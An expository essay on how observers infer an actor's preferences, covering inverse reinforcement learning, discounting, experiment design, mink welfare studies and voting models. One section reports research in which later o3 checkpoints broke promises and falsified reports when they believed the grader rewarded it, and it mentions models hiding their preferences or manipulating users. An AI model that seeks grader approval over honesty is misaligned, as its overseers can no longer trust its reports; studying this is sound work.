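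Suppose that every Monday the militia's commander resolves to spend Friday's tolls on repairing the shrine's wall, and every Friday he spends them on a feast. The feast is worth 6 to him on Friday, and the wall is worth 10 on Saturday, when the masons would finish. Suppose also that he is a *hyperbolic discounter*, who divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, the feast is worth 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 to him and the wall 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67, so he prefers the wall. On Friday, the feast is worth 6 and the wall only 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so he prefers the feast. An actor with a constant discount factor would prefer the same option on both days.

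An observer who looks only at the commander's spending and assumes that any errors are random will become more certain each week that the commander prefers feasts to walls. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) addressed such cases, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, by using Bayesian inference to estimate an actor's preferences together with its biases, including hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning. With such a model, an observer can explain both the commander's resolutions and the feasts by one set of values.

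The method assumes that the actor makes only the kinds of errors the observer has included. It also assumes that the commander's impatience is part of how he plans, not part of what he wants. Someone who thought that people show what they really want only when they have the money in hand could say of the same weeks that the commander really loves feasts and that some of his planning was insincere.

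A bias can even help an observer who knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an actor can head for either of two rewards, which lie in different directions, but risks falling into a hole. A rational actor moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice doesn't show which one is. An optimistic actor takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Skalse and Abate report that the same study found large errors when the observer assumed the wrong bias, and smaller errors when the assumed bias was closer to the real one.

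Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers someone who makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose a sentry at the shrine has to decide whether to fire at shapes in the dark. If he fires whenever he thinks the chance of an attacker is above 20 per cent, he must regard a missed attacker as four times as bad as a false alarm. If every shape were plainly a goat or a soldier, he would make the same decisions however he weighed the two mistakes, so an observer couldn't learn how he weighs them. The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that an observer can then recover them exactly even from some people who don't decide optimally. This can't hold for every way of deciding, because a sentry who wanted the attackers to win but always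 acted against his wishes would fire at the same shapes as one who wanted to stop them.

### Learning the biases, or explaining them

An observer could try to learn an actor's biases from data instead of listing them in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested methods that learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, the paper concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

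Armstrong and Mindermann mention two assumptions that can make such learning possible. One is that the observer has examples of the planner at work on known rewards. The officials might study how the militia buys mules, assuming it wants good mules at low prices, and then use what they learn about its mistakes to interpret its deployments. This works only if they are right about what the militia wants when it buys mules, and if it makes the same kinds of mistake in trade as in war. The other assumption is that the planner is close to noisily rational, so the observer starts with that model and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. The reversed planner is then far from the starting point, but the observer cannot justify that starting point from the behaviour alone.

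A third approach treats errors as the result of using limited time, memory or attention sensibly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) models an actor that searches for a plan, carries out part of it and then plans again. This lets an observer infer goals from failed attempts. Suppose a patrol marches towards the shrine, finds the pass blocked by snow and turns back. An observer who assumes that the patrol planned the whole journey correctly might conclude that it only wanted to visit the pass. An observer who assumes that it plans a few hours ahead can infer that it wanted to reach the shrine.

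This approach explains some errors without treating the actor as foolish, but the observer must know the actor's limits. A more ambitious version would explain human biases in general as the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

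### Stating the assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adopting explicit *normative assumptions* about what kinds of reward are likely and what counts as approximately rational. No amount of observation could supply these assumptions. An official might assume, for instance, that the militia doesn't systematically work against its own aims, or that a decision its leaders later regret was probably a mistake. Such assumptions limit which planners we can attribute to an actor, just as the principle of charity limits which beliefs and desires we can attribute to it.

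People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they routinely judge one another to be irrational and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this agreement must come from shared assumptions beyond simplicity. Such assumptions make it easier to understand a neighbour's mistakes, but the officials have less reason to be confident about a militia, because the studies of Americans and Indians suggest that some of these assumptions vary between cultures.

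The choice of assumptions matters even more when the observer can influence the actor. Suppose a shopper buys something after seeing a manipulative advertisement. Perhaps she now wants it, or the advertisement made her act against what she wants. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but the advertisement is harmful only under the second. A machine designed to satisfy her wishes could exploit the first explanation by manipulating her into pursuing something very easy to get. Armstrong and Mindermann show that giving the first explanation a low probability may not stop the machine, because it can choose a new pursuit for her that makes the expected gain large.

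An observer who can see how the actor decides has another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting as if he holds that pair. She stays in, either to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win, which are exactly opposite objectives in this hand. She probably relied on the odds of the cards if she wants money, and on Bob's confidence if she wants to flatter him. If Alice were a program, an observer could read the code to find out whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and human brains have no such labels.

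### Which errors an observer can afford

Even a sensible model of the planner will be wrong in some details, which is known as *misspecification*. Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which mistakes in the three standard models would still let the observer infer an adequate reward function. Their looser standard requires the inferred reward to make the same policies best as the true reward does, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

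| Observer's model | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the actor takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

The Boltzmann model therefore handles mistakes much better than the assumption of perfect rationality does. Suppose the militia is careful about the shrine and careless about the bridge, so that its β differs between the two. An official who assumes a single β can still learn which policies are best for the militia, as long as it chooses the best action most often in every situation, but he may be wrong about how it ranks the other policies. If the militia makes the same mistake most of the time, as the commander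 does on Fridays, the official may be wrong about the best policies too.

These results assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the dynamics. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that errors in either could lead the observer to the wrong best policies, but they expected small errors to do little damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that this is not guaranteed. However small the error in the discount factor, an observer may infer a reward function about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward function would typically be. The exception is again an actor whose choices never affect what happens next.

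Their explanation uses an actor that can go to a place directly or through an intermediate stop. Suppose a road in the valley now runs straight from the camp to the shrine, and a patrol that takes the bridge always continues to the shrine. The militia's discount factor is 0.9, but the official thinks it is 0.95.

| | True rewards | Rewards the official infers |
|---|---|---|
| Camp to bridge | 0 | −1.95 |
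| Bridge to shrine | 1 | 3 |
| Camp straight to shrine | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Advantage of going by the bridge, at 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Advantage of going by the bridge, at 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The militia's choices show that going by the bridge is worth 0.05 more to it. The rewards the official inferred reproduce this figure exactly at the discount factor he assumes, so he sees nothing wrong. But a militia with those rewards and the real discount factor would take the direct road. A smaller error in the discount factor could cause the same reversal, but only with larger rewards. Observers can rarely be sure of avoiding such errors because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, as Skalse and Abate note.

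The result for dynamics is similar. Suppose fog makes a patrol that sets out east end up due east, north-east or south-east with equal probability. One militia gets a reward of 1 for any move with an eastward component. Another gets 2 for moving north-east or south-east but −1 for moving due east, so its average reward for setting out east is also 1. Both get the opposite rewards for the corresponding westward moves. Both set out east in the fog, and an official who doesn't know about the fog concludes that both like going east. On a clear day, when patrols go exactly where they intend, the second militia would go west.

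A slight miscount can also reverse the preference an observer infers if the militia is nearly indifferent between two deployments. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer can't avoid this problem just by assuming that rewards have some fixed total size, because a large reward function may consist mostly of shaping that doesn't affect which policies are better, with only a tiny part that does.

These are again worst-case results. An observer who has good reason to expect a simple reward function, and looks for one, may do much better. If the official knew that the militia received a reward only for arriving at the shrine by the bridge, he could rule out the −1.95 in the table, and a wrong discount factor wouldn't change which policy was best. But he would have to learn this from something other than the patrols, and if he were wrong, he would have excluded the true reward function.

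### Options the actor never considered

An observer may also be wrong about which options the actor chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging is all she notices. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is beside it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

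In tests on grids with patches of lava, a simulated person chose the best route from one list, and a robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another. In most cases the error did not change what the robot did next. The robot tended to become overconfident when its list was too short and underconfident when its list was too long. If the person would have chosen the same route from either list, any harm from one of these errors is matched, on average, by an equal benefit from the other.

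The worst errors occurred when each list contained routes missing from the other and the person didn't know about the best route. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst possible one for her real aim, so the robot infers the opposite aim. A small misunderstanding can also cause large errors. In one test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that she had also considered and rejected a route that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava entirely, so it drew badly wrong conclusions about her preferences. Likewise, if the militia takes an exposed road because it has never heard of a sheltered one, an official with a better map may infer that the militia wants a fight.

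Some of these errors are easy to detect. If the actor picks something that isn't on the observer's list of options, the list must be incomplete. But the observer gets no such warning when the list includes an option the actor never noticed.

### Separating belief, preference and decision in a language model

Researchers can try to measure some of these components directly in a language model. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B on a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Arghal and colleagues had found that many of the same model's wrong moves made sense on an inaccurate map of the grid. Okcu and colleagues asked whether the model also made wrong moves when it had the right information.

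The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activity. They inferred how much it valued each situation from its moves, using noisy rationality with β set to 1. They then calculated the *belief-action gap*, the expected value the model lost by making its actual move instead of the best one according to these estimates. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.268 after it had written out its reasoning. However, the estimates of its beliefs became less precise after the reasoning, with the share of held-out test situations in which the researchers could identify the model's exact position falling from 34.8 per cent to 13.1 per cent.

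They conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs and preferences but did not give it a clearer picture of the grid. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. This looks like a failure of planning rather than belief, although the model may not have used that information when it chose its move.

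The inferred preferences are weaker evidence. They predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Because the researchers fitted the preferences separately in each case, some of the fall in the gap may just reflect the better fit after reasoning. The gap fell at every value of β they tried, but changing β only changes the amount of noise in the same kind of planner. A reversed planner with reversed preferences would have produced the same moves. The researchers could dismiss this explanation because they had set the task and knew the model was supposed to reach the goal.

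The researchers could also intervene in the model's decision, which nobody can do with a militia's. When they added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct, it usually switched to that move, though less often when it already strongly favoured another. Most of their attempts to steer it to a chosen move by editing its internal activity failed. The grid and the goal stayed the same throughout, so an observer who saw only the moves might have mistaken the effect of the added sentence for a change in the model's objective.

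## Choosing situations that tell the possible aims apart

Officials who only watch the militia learn slowly, because its behaviour in most ordinary weeks fits every aim on their list. They can learn faster by working out where the candidate aims predict different behaviour, and looking there. Suppose another year of patrol reports would show more men at the bridge than at the shrine with probability 0.9 if the militia wants tolls, and 0.8 if it wants to protect the shrine. Seeing this would multiply the odds on tolls by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. Now suppose the army stops all traffic on the road for a month, leaving nothing to tax. The officials think the militia would keep its men at the bridge with probability 0.1 if it wants tolls and 0.7 if it is defending the shrine from there. The odds on the shrine then rise sevenfold if the men stay, and the odds on tolls triple if they leave.

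### Flour or cement

Suppose the capital offers the militia a lorryload of flour today or a lorryload of cement next month, and the militia takes the flour. Let the flour be worth 1 to the militia today, let the cement be worth r when it arrives, and let γ be the monthly discount factor. The cement is worth γr today, so the officials learn that γr is at most 1. The militia may have little use for cement (low r), or it may want cement for the shrine's wall but be impatient (low γ).

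The officials then offer both lorries today. If the militia takes the cement, r must be at least 1, so a dislike of cement can't explain its first choice, but impatience can. If it takes the flour again, r is at most 1, and the officials still know nothing about its patience.

Even a patient militia will discount next month's cement if it distrusts the capital. The table adds distrust as an explanation, along with a third offer in which the cement is put today in a locked store that the militia guards and opens next month. The figures are the cement's value to the militia today, with the flour's value set at 1.

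| Offer | Little use for cement (r = 0.5, γ = 0.9) | Impatient (r = 1.5, γ = 0.6) | Distrustful (r = 1.5, γ = 0.9, 60 per cent sure of delivery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour today or cement next month | 0.45, takes flour | 0.90, takes flour | 0.81, takes flour |
| Both today | 0.50, takes flour | 1.50, takes cement | 1.50, takes cement |
| Flour today or stored cement next month | 0.45, takes flour | 0.90, takes flour | 1.35, takes cement |

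An official who stopped after two offers would have ruled out the first explanation and might have reported impatience when the trouble was mistrust.

### How many environments an observer needs

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) examines how much an observer can learn about an actor's rewards by choosing a series of environments and seeing the actor's best policy in each. No experiment can remove some ambiguities, such as the choice of unit for rewards and the fact that total indifference fits any behaviour, and Amin and Singh set these aside as superficial. The other ambiguities arise because the observer has watched the actor in too few environments, and experiments can remove them.

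Their algorithm is easiest to follow when the observer can rearrange the world at will. The observer first pairs off the situations and lets the actor stay where it is or move to the other member of the pair, which shows which of the two it prefers. Each experiment eliminates half the remaining candidates for the best situation, and the same procedure finds the worst. In every other situation, the observer then lets the actor choose between staying for good and taking a gamble that leads to either the worst situation or the best. If the actor is indifferent when the chance of the worst is 30 per cent, its present situation is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). The observer finds the point of indifference by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, in all the situations at once.

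With 1,024 situations, he would need 27 experiments: ten to find the best, ten to find the worst and seven to place the others within 0.01. The number is small partly because he learns from each experiment what the actor would do in every situation. Nobody could learn that much about a militia, or arrange for a patrol at the bridge to be transported to the shrine with a probability of 70 per cent.

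Amin and Singh therefore also consider an observer who can choose only from a fixed list of environments. The observer picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most reward functions, however the actor responds. Because each new experiment tends to eliminate fewer than the last, this rule needs only moderately more experiments than the best possible plan. They tested the approach on simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of 1,300 combinations of maze and settings gave a reward estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

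In one of their examples, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x, passing through a square y. This doesn't show whether it values only x or also values y, though somewhat less. The observer then moves the walls to make a second maze, in which x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y. If it stays where it ends up and its discount factor is 0.9, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, as much as x. But if its discount factor is 0.8, the same choice shows only that y is worth at least 21 per cent as much.

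More recent work examines which environments are worth using. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same kinds of square in different layouts. A reward function learned in the first grid also works in the second, but one learned in the second does not work in the first, because the second layout never forces some of the choices that matter in the first. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers algorithms for choosing environments, with guarantees about how many demonstrations they need to learn a reward that also works in new environments.

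### Two environments and noisy choices

When the actor's choices are noisy in the way that Cao and colleagues assumed, observing it in two environments can be enough to tell its possible aims apart. The patrol in the earlier example leaves camp for the bridge on 80 per cent of days, either because it likes the march or because it dislikes the march but expects to gain at the bridge. If patrols that reach the bridge stay there, and a landslide now forces half of all patrols back to camp, a patrol that likes marching will still set out on 80 per cent of days, since it has no reason to change. One that marches for what it expects to gain at the bridge will set out on only 71 per cent, because the same effort now gets it there half as often. The officials would need about 200 days to tell these figures apart with any confidence, and the patrol would have to know about the landslide.

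This comparison separates two particular accounts. Cao and colleagues gave a condition under which a pair of environments separates all possible accounts, except those that differ only by a constant added to every reward, but the condition was hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent condition that a computer can test. In each environment, the actor's policy and the unknown value of each situation give a formula for the reward. Since the reward is the same in both environments, the observer can set the two formulas equal, which gives one equation for each action in each situation. If there are n situations, there are 2n unknown values, one for each situation in each environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent,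 meaning that none of them follows from the others. The number of independent equations is called the *rank* of the system.

Most pairs of environments seem to pass the rank condition unless they differ in some special way. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs with 18 situations and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares when the agent's moves went astray more often in one version than in the other, and when the grid stayed the same but two agents with the same rewards had different discount factors. However, the observer has to know the dynamics, and small errors in estimating them can make a pair appear to pass when it doesn't.

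The condition always fails when the situation includes something that changes by itself, such as the weather. The militia may hate winter, but winter comes whatever the militia does, so its choices can't reveal how much it hates winter. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments will then identify the whole reward. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in a new environment doesn't need the whole reward, however. The environments already observed need only determine the parts of the reward that affect behaviour in the new one. In a grid with wind, observing four agents under different wind patterns was enough to predict the best policy under other patterns, although the reward itself remained ambiguous.

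All these results assume that the actor chooses in a known way. Observing the actor in more environments does not remove the ambiguity that arises when it might be irrational. The results also assume that the observer knows the discount factor in each environment, an assumption economists have found hard to justify.

### Separating patience from preference

Economists who study decisions over time, such as when to retire or how long to stay in education, use nearly the same model of noisy choice. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone don't identify this model. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that if the observer fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the value of one reference option now and in future, only one set of utilities for the other options fits the data. With a different discount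 factor, a different set fits equally well. The observer can even set the discount factor to zero and explain every choice of a far-sighted actor as if the actor ignored the future.

To see why, suppose the militia spends the autumn strengthening the bridge in 80 per cent of years and rests in the others. With the standard amount of noise, strengthening must be worth 1.39 more to it than resting, counting both the work itself and any future benefit. Suppose also that a stronger bridge would be worth 2 next year. If the discount factor is 0.9, that benefit is worth 1.8 now, so the work itself must be worth −0.41, and the men dislike it but do it for the later tolls. If the discount factor is zero, the future benefit adds nothing, so the work itself must be worth 1.39, and the men enjoy building.

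Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming a discount factor such as 0.95. It is better to find something that changes the future but not the present, which economists call an *exclusion restriction*. Suppose officials in the capital announce that a new road will take all the traffic from next year. The work is still as hard, but it no longer brings any future benefit. Men who build because they enjoy it will still do so in 80 per cent of years. The figure falls to 60 per cent for men with a discount factor of 0.5, and to 40 per cent for men with a factor of 0.9. Economists have applied the same reasoning to textbooks, assuming that the expected resale price affects a student's later finances but not the use she gets from the book now.

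Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that one exclusion restriction usually narrows the discount factor to a few values, but not always to one. In an example with three situations and two options, the same choices fit discount factors of both 0.34 and 0.95. An actor with the first would value a reward two steps away at 12 per cent of what it would be worth now, and an actor with the second at 90 per cent.

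The ambiguity arises because the actor's response depends both on its discount factor, which is how much it cares about the future, and on how much is at stake there, which itself depends on the discount factor. A strong response can come from an actor that cares a little about a large difference or a lot about a small one. My invented bridge example avoided this by fixing next year's benefit at 2. Some problems, including decisions about when to stop something for good, allow only one discount factor. In others, the observer can look for a second exclusion restriction. Each restriction may allow several values, but the true one has to satisfy both. If no value does, at least one of the observer's assumptions is wrong.

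### What mink will pay to swim

Biologists can control how hard each option is for an animal to obtain, much as Krishnamurthy's observer did for a radar. Fur farms keep American mink in wire cages with a nest box, food and drinking water. Opponents of the farms think the animals miss swimming and hunting. Defenders point out that farmed mink are healthy and breed well. Both sides can cite how mink behave in these cages, because the animals have nothing to swim in.

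In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) gave eight male and eight female mink access to things that a farm cage lacks. According to their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, each animal had an ordinary cage joined to seven compartments. One gave access to a pool 1.5 metres long and 20 centimetres deep. Five others each held one of the following: a second nest of hay, a raised platform, toys such as tennis balls, a plastic tunnel, or new objects every day, including traffic cones. The last was left empty to measure how hard the mink would work for extra space alone.

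The mink entered each compartment by pushing a door. The researchers loaded the doors with weights from zero to 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight for seven days. When no door is weighted, an animal can use all the rooms, and a passing interest looks much like a strong one. As the doors get heavier, it has to give up what it values least. The researchers measured the heaviest door each mink would push, its total effort, how steeply its visits fell as the weight rose, and its *consumer surplus*, roughly how much more effort it would have made than it had to. The pool ranked first on all four measures. Milius reports in *Consumer survey* that the mink pushed 17 per cent more weight in total to reach the pool than to reach the hay, their second choice.

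The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent when they had no food and by 34 per cent when they had no pool, but didn't rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment.

These results show that the mink wanted something at the pool, but not what it was. *To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) reviews experiments on the alternatives. Mink like to drink from open water, but they still worked to reach the pool when they could drink from a bowl without working for it. They don't swim more in hot weather, so they probably aren't trying to cool down. In another experiment, mink worked about as hard for a running wheel as for a pool. If both had satisfied a general wish for exercise, the animals should have run more when swimming took more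 effort, but they didn't. Vinke and colleagues think the most likely attraction is foraging, with swimming partly a means to it, since mink use the pool most around feeding time and often put their heads under water as if looking for fish.

The stress test has weaknesses too. A shut door may upset a mink whatever is behind it, and mink that can't reach the pool may drink less, which could itself raise cortisol. In a later study, mink scrabbled at the blocked entrance but showed no significant rise in the hormone. Not all mink want to swim, either, and in one experiment 14 of 40 never entered the water. The tests used mink that had already tried a pool, so Vinke and colleagues concluded that the water probably creates the desire for it, and that swimming is not an innate need.

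The door weights need careful interpretation. *Using economic techniques*, an abstract on the same research programme, notes that the basic effort needed to reach a resource affects how sensitive demand for it appears. The platform stood at the top of a two-metre climb, so half a kilogram on its door added proportionally less effort than the same weight on the door of the empty room. The question still matters to regulators. In *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025) listed the lack of open water among the causes of restricted movement and foraging in farmed mink, and concluded that present cages could not substantially reduce either problem.

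### Giving a model opposite beliefs

An observer can test a language model's aims by changing what the model believes. Developers train models with a *grader*, an automated process that scores their answers. A model that has learned to do what its developers intend will behave the same as one that has learned to get high scores from the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the observer has to make the model believe that the grader rewards something else.

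In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models further on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about what the grader and others prefer. They didn't put these claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them there, or recognise a test and act accordingly. The documents never describe how AI models behave, because a model might copy the behaviour described.

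The team began with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to build a list in one compact line or in a loop. Teaching a model that the grader likes compact lines, then seeing whether it writes more of them, isn't enough to show that it wants to please the grader. A model that only wants to please its users may infer that they like compact lines too, since the grader presumably rewards what users want. In preliminary experiments, the researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured compact lines. It concluded that the leadership must want to follow European law, and wrote compact lines. Models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the change whom a model was trying to please.

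The solution was to train two copies of each model. One learns that the grader favours compact lines and users favour loops, and the other learns the reverse. If the model follows its users, the first copy will write loops and the second will write compact lines, while a model that follows the grader will do the opposite. The difference between the copies shows whether the grader or the users have more influence.

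To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of the model in the grid experiments. They trained one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this error mostly to the model, which had learned its role less thoroughly than the others.

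They then tested four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of training for capability, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against every other authority. Their choices between the other authorities changed little, so training had not just made them more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

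In a test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
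|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 78 points |

Together, the two figures suggest that much of the late version's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. An observer who saw only the 9 per cent might have called it the more honest of the two versions. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator, also produced a small difference early in training and a large one later. The researchers found a similar change in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

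The experiment doesn't show why the late version followed the grader. It might value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as stopping its developers from modifying it. Either motive would fit the 87 and 9 per cent results, because both give the model reason to do whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about how to win approval, but separating these motives would require changing its beliefs about what approval leads to. A model that wanted approval only as a means would stop seeking it after learning that the grader's verdict could no longer affect the model or anything else it cared about.

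The figures are also limited evidence about o3 itself, because training on the documents produces a new model and the researchers did not check widely for other changes in its behaviour. They studied a single training run. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents during complicated tasks, so finding no difference would not prove that a model ignores its grader. A more capable model might also notice that someone had planted the belief and hide its preferences.

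### When the observer can't experiment

The officials can't retrain the militia or put weights on its doors, so they often have to wait for circumstances to change. Rolland and colleagues point out that a single actor in changing circumstances can take the place of several actors in different environments, provided its rewards stay the same and it adapts to each change. However, events rarely change only one thing at a time.

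A natural shock has causes outside the dispute. If an avalanche closes the road to traffic but leaves a footpath to the shrine, a militia that wants tolls has less reason to stay than one that wants to protect the shrine. But the avalanche may also cut off the militia's food or block its way out. A militia that stays for the first few weeks may just be waiting for the road to reopen. The officials can compare it with another militia that holds a bridge on the same road and has no shrine to protect. If both stay, the shrine probably isn't the reason.

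Price changes come closer to the mink experiment, but the militia's own behaviour may have caused them. Suppose the wages of hired guards double and the militia hires as many as before. The militia may be devoted to whatever they guard, or an expected attack may have led the guards to charge more and the militia to want them more. Or the militia's own recruiting may have driven up wages. A price rise also makes the militia poorer, so if it dismisses some guards, it may only have run out of money. Its response to a tax that the capital imposes for reasons unconnected with the valley would be better evidence than its response to a price that moves with the fighting.

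Announcing a future change, such as the new road, can reveal how patient an actor is, but only if the announcement doesn't also change the actor's present incentives. A militia that hears of a road may also conclude that the capital means to starve it out, and fortify the bridge in response. The officials would then see more building after the announcement than before, and might wrongly infer that the militia values building for its own sake.

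A change of leader is the hardest to interpret. If a commander dies of a fever and his successor deploys the men in the same way, the deployment probably didn't depend on the first commander's private wishes. It may reflect the militia's shared aim or the lack of any alternative. If the successor moves the men, he may want something different, or he may want the same thing but think the capital's army is weaker than his predecessor did. The evidence is weaker still when a faction removes the commander, because whatever turned it against him, such as a lost battle or a secret offer from the capital, could have changed the deployment anyway. The results about several environments assume that the reward stays the same, so they don't apply if the new leader has a different objective.

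## Estimating the aims of legislators and states from their votes and alliances

Political scientists can rarely experiment on governments, but they have long records of how legislators and states voted and which states formed alliances. In *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, a chapter of a 1999 book edited by Lake and Powell, Jeffry Frieden separates an actor's *preferences*, its ranking of the possible outcomes, from its *strategy*, its attempt to get as close as possible to the outcome it likes best. Votes, treaties and negotiating positions are strategies, so they are easy to misread as preferences.

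His example is a firm that wants protection from foreign competitors. A quota on imports is worth 2 to the firm, a tariff 1, and no protection 0. The government would rather grant a tariff than refuse a request, but would rather refuse than grant a quota. The firm knows this, so it asks for a tariff and gets one. The firm prefers quotas, and the government would have liked best to receive no request, but an observer might conclude that the firm prefers tariffs to quotas and that the government likes tariffs.

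### Assuming, observing or deducing preferences

Frieden describes three ways of establishing what a state wants. The easiest is to assume it. He thinks it reasonable to assume, for example, that nuclear powers in a major crisis prefer victory without war to victory with war, and either to defeat. Economists can usually assume that firms want profit, but states care about too many things for any one assumption to be enough. He finds it hard to see what a scholar could usefully assume to explain French cultural policy or Iranian religious policy.

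Scholars can also infer a state's preferences from what it does and says, but governments choose their words and actions based partly on how they expect others to respond. A country that wants a compromise over a border may sound unyielding because it expects that to produce a compromise. German leaders made many peaceful gestures in the 1930s, possibly to lull other governments while Germany prepared to expand.

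Frieden favours deducing preferences from a theory and from facts that are easier to observe. If less profitable firms want more protection, an observer can predict a firm's wishes from its accounts before it has lobbied anyone. He admits that few such theories exist for whole nations, and that every deduction starts from an assumption. The officials in the capital could deduce from each group's source of income that the men at the bridge want tolls and the priests want pilgrims. But they would be assuming that both groups care most about income, as an official prone to projection would assume anyway.

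### From one vote to an ideal point

Most work on votes is observational and uses a model to link votes to preferences. Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland (2021), in *Multiple Ideal Points*, call the *spatial model* by far the dominant tool for this. It treats policies as points in a space, in the simplest case a line. Each legislator has an *ideal point*, the policy she likes best, and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it.

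A legislator's vote is *sincere* if she picks the outcome she prefers, without thinking of later votes, bargains or onlookers. Suppose the present policy is at 0.2 and a bill would move it to 0.6. The midpoint is 0.4, so a sincere yes vote shows only that her ideal point is above 0.4. She could be at 0.41 and nearly indifferent between the two policies, or at 1 and want a much larger change. If she then votes sincerely against a bill whose midpoint is 0.8, her ideal point must lie between 0.4 and 0.8.

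Real legislators are less consistent than this, so analysts add noise. In a common version, which Moser and colleagues also use, the probability of a yes vote is

G(μ + αβ).

Here β is the legislator's ideal point, and μ and α describe the bill. G is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 per cent. If legislators dislike policies in proportion to the square of their distance from the ideal point, α is twice the distance the bill moves policy, divided by the amount of noise. With noise of 0.2, the bill in the example has an α of 4 and a μ of −1.6. A legislator at 0.4 then votes yes half the time, one at 0.6 votes yes 79 per cent of the time, and one at 0.2 votes yes 21 per cent of the time.

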